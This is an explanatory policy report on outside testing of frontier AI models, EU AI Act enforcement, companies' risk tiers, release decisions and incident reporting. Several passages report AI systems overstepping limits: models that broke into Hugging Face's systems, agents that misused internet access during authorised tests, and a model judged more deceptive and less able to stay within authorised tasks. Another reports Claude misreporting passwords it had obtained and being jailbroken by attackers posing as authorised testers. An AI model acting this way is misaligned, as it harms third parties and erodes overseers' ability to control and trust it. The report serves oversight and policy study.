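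| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | Beyond the state of the art |

They mainly argue that limited access leads evaluators to miss dangers. An evaluator who can only ask questions can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends on which prompts they think of. Such testing has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't, and internal signals may show that a model is holding back.

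Access to the probability a model assigns to each word helps evaluators measure how likely rare answers are. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer in a single pass. The method works only for answers the evaluator has thought of beforehand, and a model can word the same dangerous advice in thousands of ways.

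More time reduces both false positives and false negatives. An evaluator with one to three weeks can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones or repeat those that broke. Charnock and colleagues also warn that one kind of access rarely makes up for a lack of another. For example, a team with four days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal results.

Companies have already granted most elements of Level 2 at one time or another, so the case for it is strong. The case for Level 3 is more speculative because its evidence comes from open models. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried Level 3 methods on a closed model.

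### Who tested which models

The Future of Life Institute compared outside testing of eight companies' models from 2025, using published documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Model | Outside evaluators named | Longest access before release | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | About a week | After company review |
| GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, SecureBio, UK AISI and CAISI | Two to three weeks | Findings from before release need approval |
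| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Three to five weeks | Not stated |
| Grok-4 | None | More than five weeks | After company review |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | A Chinese government research academy | Not stated | Free after release |
| Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-Max | No outside testing mentioned | – | – |

The one-week figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues, who also found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. That conflicts with xAI's survey answer of more than five weeks for Grok-4. xAI didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't easily check which is right.

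A long list of evaluators doesn't guarantee independence either. One of GPT-5's nine evaluators was Microsoft's red team, and Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI. The outside tests also ended only after OpenAI had widely deployed the model among its own staff, too late to protect against dangers from internal use.

Google DeepMind let outside evaluators choose their own methods, but its own experts rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports, so the developer kept control of the step where judgement matters most.

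By July 2026, OpenAI led the Future of Life Institute's ranking on risk assessment, partly because of its range of outside testers, but its grade was only a C+. Mistral, which has signed the Code, got an F.

Access can also shrink from one model to the next. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators within it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get access to Mythos 5 until three months after Anthropic's selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

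### Voluntary testing by governments

Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 because British testing depends on voluntary cooperation. The American arrangements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes later jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

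Companies have sometimes given the two institutes more than they give private evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic shared several versions of their safeguards, along with design details, known weaknesses and the scores their filters assigned. An attacker would have to discover all this by trial and error, so the institutes could find more weaknesses in the same time. They also test the models directly, whereas auditors under the White House Accord may look only at a company's controls. The institutes need no special agreement to test a model such as Kimi K3, which its developer was about to publish.

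An international network of these institutes has run joint exercises since November 2024, mainly to improve testing methods. In the first, institutes from several countries tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, made-up answers and multilingual ability. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise covered ten languages and another covered agents. Both showed that people still need to check automated grading.

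Two competent teams can report very different scores for the same model because one allows a single attempt at each task and the other allows five. Publishing the number of attempts, the prompts and the tools with each score would prevent many misunderstandings.

### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has not had to rely on companies' goodwill. Acting through the AI Office, it can take increasingly severe steps under the AI Act:

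- **Demand documents and information** (Article 91).
- **Evaluate the model** (Article 92), if the documents are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
- **Require correction** (Article 93). The company may have to comply with a neglected duty or reduce a serious risk, and the Commission can also restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
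- **Fine the company** up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

A company can't escape by staying silent, because refusing a request for information is itself punishable, as Stan reported when the powers took effect.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission didn't name the recipients. *Bruselas manda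 sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, puts their number at more than thirty.

Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic grew after their models broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of a Euronews report (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

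The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In late November it was still gathering information.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The uncertainty is whether it applies to models that escape from a test environment (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). A company could point to the Act's exclusion for research and development before a model reaches the market. That argument looks stronger for a model that nobody outside the company could use than for Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, because Sol was OpenAI's flagship product.

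### Thirty-six people

The unit that will use these powers had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100 staff. They had also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

If the unit checked one model from each of 15 companies for all four mandatory risks, it would have to run 60 evaluations. If each took three people 20 business days, 36 people could run 12 at a time and finish in 100 business days, about five months, but none of them would be free to read reports or answer letters. Frontier companies release new models faster than that. The unit will have to choose a few models to test closely, hire outside experts, or mostly read what the companies send.

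Three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including Stuart Russell, complain in an open letter to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and evaluation results. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier companies, which would give the regulator a closer view but require still more staff.

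### Money, security and definitions

Private evaluators depend on developers for access and often for money. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, and a confidentiality agreement normally covers work done before release. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report might lose its next contract and access to the next model. This risk probably leads evaluators to soften their wording more often than to report false results, but softer wording can be enough to get a model released.

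If the regulator chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on developers, most of this pressure would disappear. The Commission can already appoint experts for its own evaluations. Until it does so regularly, government institutes are the best check on private evaluators because they don't rely on developers' fees, though they still need the developers' permission.

Wider access also creates security risks. An evaluator could leak a weakness in a filter, pass a trade secret to a rival developer, or misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control most of these dangers with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and rooms where auditors read documents on site. Evaluators can also work remotely on the developer's servers, so that the model's weights never leave those servers.

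Those measures would not have prevented the 2026 incidents at AISI, in which agents misused an internet connection during an authorised test and nobody stole anything. Evaluators therefore need to be able to contain a model as well as protect confidential information, but the Code's qualifications mention only information security. Requiring this ability would make testing safer, but fewer organisations would qualify, and a small group of evaluators may find it harder to stay independent of the few companies they test.

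Martino Lena points out that regulators judge companies largely by the companies' own definitions, a problem that better access can't solve. For example, in its capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. A model that succeeds in five of 50 runs and refuses in 25 would score 60% under this rule, but only 10% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's rule is cautious, and the company disclosed it, but a regulator comparing its 60% with a rival's 10% couldn't tell from those scores which model is more dangerous.

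She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements and require each company to explain its choice at every one. The regulator could then see which companies were outliers without imposing a single definition of safety. Choices about scoring are simpler to address, because companies could report the number of successes, failures and refusals, and anyone could then recalculate the score. Recalculating a score would not settle a choice such as OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. For choices of that kind, a regulator can require at most a clear explanation, unless it is willing to set a limit.

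## Release decisions and duties after release

Governments have mostly let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer that has signed the European Commission's Code sets its own limits in writing beforehand, and may develop, release or use a model only if it judges that the risks are within them.

### From a test score to a decision

Signatories set these limits mainly as risk tiers. Each tier must be measurable and describe something a model can do, though it may also include a tendency, such as deceiving users, or an estimate of harm. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so that the signatory plans for a more dangerous model before it has one. Signatories may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks that all of them must assess. Manipulation is one of those four, so it needs a tier even though researchers have no agreed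 scale for measuring it.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin, because a model may gain ability after the assessment, the tests may have understated what it can do, and people may get round its safeguards. Suppose a company's cyber tier starts at a 20% success rate on a difficult simulated attack, and its model succeeds in 10 of 100 runs. The model seems to be well below the tier, but ten successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 16%. If the company's earlier tests understated its models by up to 30%, and better tools could raise the rate by another 20% after release, the figure to compare with the tier is

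0.16 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 25%.

The company should then treat the model as having reached the tier. This calculation is cautious because it assumes every error goes the wrong way at once. A company could defend a smaller margin, but it has to explain its choice to the AI Office.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tried to express its margin as a "6x scaling buffer", meaning roughly that a model scaled up sixfold should still fall short of the dangerous level. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which are scores set below the tier. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber attack in 2025, although the company judged that the model had not reached the tier.

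If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must act before proceeding. It can withhold the model, restrict it to certain users, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add protections and repeat the assessment. Reaching a risk tier therefore doesn't usually rule out a release, because the signatory can still release the model if its new safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough.

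### Three companies' tiers

Anthropic's tiers are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, as current. OpenAI's tiers are in its Preparedness Framework, which it overhauled in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's are in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it expanded in September 2025. The table compares these versions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
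|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Significant help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons; a higher tier for new kinds | Meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats; a higher tier for new kinds | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that adds severe expected harm |
| Cyber attack | No formal tier | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting important flaws | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm |
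| Manipulation | No tier | No tier | Substantially changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| Autonomy | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | AI helps each researcher as much as a strong research engineer would | AI greatly speeds up or automates AI research |
| Response | Stronger protections against misuse and theft for weapons; published reports on the remaining risk | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development at "Critical" | An internal review of the case for safety before release |

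OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so the frameworks they give the AI Office must include a tier for manipulation, which their public frameworks lack. Anthropic's submission must also include one for cyber attack.

The companies' wording leaves a lot to judgement. Google DeepMind has to decide what counts as "severe" harm, and OpenAI has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help compared with its fixed baseline of tools available in 2021.

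Even a numerical tier can be hard to apply. Anthropic's tier for AI research concerns a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and in April 2026 the company had to clarify that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

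Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one concerns a model and the other a company. But testing a single model cannot establish whether a company has reached such a tier. Declaring the tier early was the cautious choice, and Anthropic had already found in February that ruling it out required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

### Three release decisions in 2026

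Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes this programme as costing more than $100 million. Test results clearly influenced the decision, since the model could find and exploit serious flaws without help. Anthropic's policy had no tier for cyber attack, so its tiers did not influence the decision. Anthropic stated in the system card that the policy did not require the restriction.

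OpenAI made a different choice with a similar model. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated company attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on filters to block dangerous requests.

The similar scores show that Mythos Preview was not uniquely capable, but they don't show that either model was safe to release without protections. They therefore only partly support the sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The main disagreement was about whether filters were good enough. Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. The restriction had given defenders about two months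 with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 came out, though GPT-5.5 had arrived sooner.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September over how the model tended to behave. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped a release planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

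This is the clearest of the three cases in which a bad result stopped a launch, and it shows why release decisions should include propensity tests. GPT-6.2 Astra went on to break into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, so a high level of dangerous capability evidently did not prevent its release. The alignment standards were also separate from the capability tiers in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which don't include deception.

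On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development. The pause is to last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and that no incident had prompted this.

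Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, which would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

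The estimate of two to three days is for the training delay and is of little use in judging the pause on releases. Keeping a model from the public until its filters work reduces misuse of that model, even if the next one arrives on schedule. It does less to reduce dangers inside the company, where staff can still use the model.

In all three cases, the companies acted on test results or on doubts about their safeguards, but apparently not because a model had crossed a published tier. Their willingness to go beyond their written rules is reassuring, but the rules are less so, because a company that restricts a model at its own discretion can also lift the restriction at its own discretion.

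### Whether companies can move their own limits

Critics object that a tier means little if the company that sets it can change it when a model is close to reaching it. Most of the examples come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes a dated list of its revisions, with marked-up copies of more than half of them. It has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

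The most awkward change came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security promise for models above its weapons tier. It had promised security strong enough to stop a wide range of thieves, but the revision excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with unusual skill or access. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been right that no AI company could yet stop such insiders, but if so, it should have concluded that it was not ready under the old wording.

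Anthropic made a larger change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 in February 2026. Under an earlier version, the company could release a model only if it was far enough below the tiers or already had the required safeguards. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* explains that the new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The new version also dropped a promise not to train models without adequate safeguards. By August, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had updated its tiers for AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

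OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly disclose that it was relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The companies have two main replies. The first is that the early tiers were guesses. Anthropic found it much harder than expected to tell when a model had crossed one, and a company that can't correct a bad tier will either ignore it or waste effort on it. Some corrections seem sensible. After finishing a round of tests three days late in 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushed testers do worse work. Other corrections made the policy stricter. For example, since April 2026 the Long-Term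 Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve its choice of reviewers.

The other reply is that a company that stopped alone would be at a disadvantage. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. This is a reasonable argument for a law, and Anthropic has made it. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reports on the company's June proposal. In November Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control of the overall pace.

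Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, regards such warnings as marketing. A company can gain from rules that suit it. That is a reason to examine the proposed rules closely, but it doesn't weaken the case for outside limits.

Critics also worry about who applies the tiers. In a 2024 discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the LessWrong forum, one participant objected that the chief executive has a huge incentive to release models. Another replied that, under that version, the chief executive and a designated safety officer only approved or rejected a written case that the model was below the tier. A written case helps later reviewers, but the chief executive still has an incentive to release the model.

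A change to a tier is most suspicious when the company makes it shortly before a release that would otherwise have broken the policy. The May 2025 revision fits that description, but the new powers for the trust do not. Outsiders can check for this only if companies publish the old and new wording with dates. The AI Office receives every signatory's changes and the reasons for them, but the public sees them only in some cases.

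### Monitoring and retesting

A tier decision depends on predictions about how people will use a model, which the developer can check after release. Signatories must monitor their own products that contain the model. The Code also suggests watching software repositories and public forums for signs of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version.

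Privacy agreements can limit monitoring after release. Some businesses pay for "zero data retention", under which the AI company keeps no record of their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attackers use login details stolen from business customers, which the company can hardly detect without watching traffic over time. Anthropic's solution is to store the records in systems that the customer controls. Until that was ready, it offered eligible customers zero data retention on two of its frontier models and accepted weaker monitoring.

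Monitoring can also reveal that a safeguard was never switched on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. As a result, the company downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. A test of the filters would not have found this, because they could have worked perfectly wherever Anthropic used them.

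A signatory must update its Model Report when it has good reason to think that its case for safety no longer holds, for example because of an incident, a new use, or a better test that shows the old one was wrong. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

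If the developer itself makes a material change, it must retest the model first. Suppose a company wants to give a released chatbot control of a web browser and ten times as much computing power for each answer. Either change could make the model much better at cyber attacks, so the company must complete a full assessment and update the report before customers get the new version.

A developer must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it is "similarly safe" to an older model for every risk. Anthropic released versions of Mythos 5 in June, September and November 2026, and each new model needs its own report. The six-month rule therefore matters more for companies that release new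 models slowly.

### Reporting serious incidents

Signatories must send the AI Office an initial report within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved in a serious incident. National authorities may also need a copy. The time allowed depends on the harm:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber attacks and theft or self-copying of the model's weights | 5 days |
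| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline applies even if the company only has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model led to the harm, even indirectly. Reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. If the company learns on 1 March that its model helped someone break into a hospital's computers, the first report is due by 6 March. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, so the first update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, it has until 19 June to send a final report with an analysis of the cause.

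The deadline after a death is twice as long as the deadline after a cyber attack. This makes sense if the purpose is to limit further damage, since an intruder can spread through other networks within days. Establishing that a chatbot contributed to someone's death may also take longer, although a dangerous fault in the chatbot could harm more people while the company investigates.

These deadlines became controversial after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

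OpenAI had signed the Code, which covers a model's entire life, including testing. An attack on another company's working systems looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If it was one, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved.

The duty under the Act itself is less certain. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches separately. A company could argue that stealing the answers to a test caused no such harm. It could also rely on the disputed exclusion for research, though less easily for Sol. In any case, the Commission could not have enforced the duty in July, because its enforcement powers began in August.

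OpenAI should probably have reported the incident, at least as it concerned Sol. Benifei's complaint doesn't prove that it failed to report it, because reports to the AI Office are confidential and members of parliament don't automatically see them. So even if a company met every deadline, lawmakers could still learn about an incident from its blog. A short public notice that an incident had occurred, without technical details, would fix that.

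### What misuse reports show

AI companies also publish reports on misuse they have detected. These reports are the best public evidence of how criminals and governments use commercial models.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November, it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. The attackers told the model that it was doing authorised security testing and divided the attack into innocent-looking steps. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few key decisions. It also found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Also in November, Google described malicious software that queries a language model while it runs, including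 one program that Russian hackers had used against Ukraine.

In fraud, the models mostly speed up familiar tasks. Anthropic's August report described North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at foreign technology companies, and a chatbot that helped romance scammers write convincing messages in languages they didn't speak well.

OpenAI has published most of the evidence on influence operations. Between the start of 2024 and October 2025, it acted against more than 40 networks of all kinds. It found that these networks mainly added AI to methods they already used. Most of the influence operations it described drew little attention from real people. This fits Velez and colleagues' finding that a persuasive model matters less if few people have a long conversation with it.

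Reports from 2026 suggest that AI systems are acting more autonomously and posing a wider range of dangers. Anthropic wrote in September that the attacks it had seen could include agents that take destructive action on their own. That month, McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company had blocked multiple accounts whose activity could support the development of biological weapons. But a legitimate vaccine researcher might ask some of the same questions, and a company that sees only the conversation may be unable to tell the difference.

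These reports can show that a kind of misuse happens, but they are poor evidence of how often. Suppose a company catches 40 criminal groups in a year. If it detects 80% of them, there were 50 groups, and if it detects 10%, there were 400. If it catches 80 groups the next year, misuse may have doubled, or its detection may have improved. The companies don't publish their detection rates and probably don't know them.

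The reports also don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same criminals would have achieved with other tools. Companies choose which cases to publish, so they might leave out an embarrassing one or emphasise a dramatic one that makes their models look powerful. Outsiders can rarely check the cases. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's November 2025 report lacked the technical details other organisations would need to look for the same attackers. The reports would be more useful if companies published how many accounts they investigated, how many they banned and why, even if the total amount of misuse remained unknown.

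Developers cannot see how people use a model they run on their own computers, so company reports will cover a smaller share of the problem as more capable models become available for download.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can stop serving a closed model within minutes. It can also ban a user, repair a filter or retrain the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these options for the copies that people have downloaded. A regulator could order websites to remove the weights, but it could not make thousands of unknown users delete their copies. Those users can also train away the model's refusals.

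Publishing weights therefore needs a wider safety margin than selling access. The developer has to allow for the best tools and training methods anyone may apply to the model over the following years. It can reduce the risk by selling access first and publishing the weights later, which gives outsiders time to test. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the planned interval was short. It launched the model on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November.

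Open weights also have benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change, and safety researchers can study its internals. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges these benefits but calls the risk of misuse from highly capable models "persistent and irreversible".

The institute measures how long it takes open models to match closed ones. In July 2026 it compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, with earlier closed models. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

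The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, concludes that the gap has "broadly held". The main evidence is that Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches Mythos 5, which came out four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released and five months before Kimi's weights were. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months.

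These estimates depend on a few models, cover only cyber skills and, as noted earlier, may slightly understate what open models can do. They also measure the lag from a closed model's release, although companies often use stronger models internally before releasing them. Open models are therefore probably further behind the best model in existence than the estimates indicate.

The gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes available without safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, the first model to solve AISI's hardest network, came out in September 2026. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, anyone will be able to download a model with similar skill between January and April 2027. A large jump by one company could lengthen the wait, and a breakthrough in open models could shorten it.

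The Code doesn't require a signatory to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already available for download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little. But if open models keep catching up, the duty to protect a closed model may last less than a year.

Developers can try to make a model less dangerous before they publish it. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. The model still completed some of AISI's simulated attacks, refused none of the tasks and cost about $42 for each successful attack, as Martin reported. Reducing this one skill may have made the model less dangerous, but a long attack doesn't always require a new exploit. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the skill back in, and Moonshot can't prevent it.
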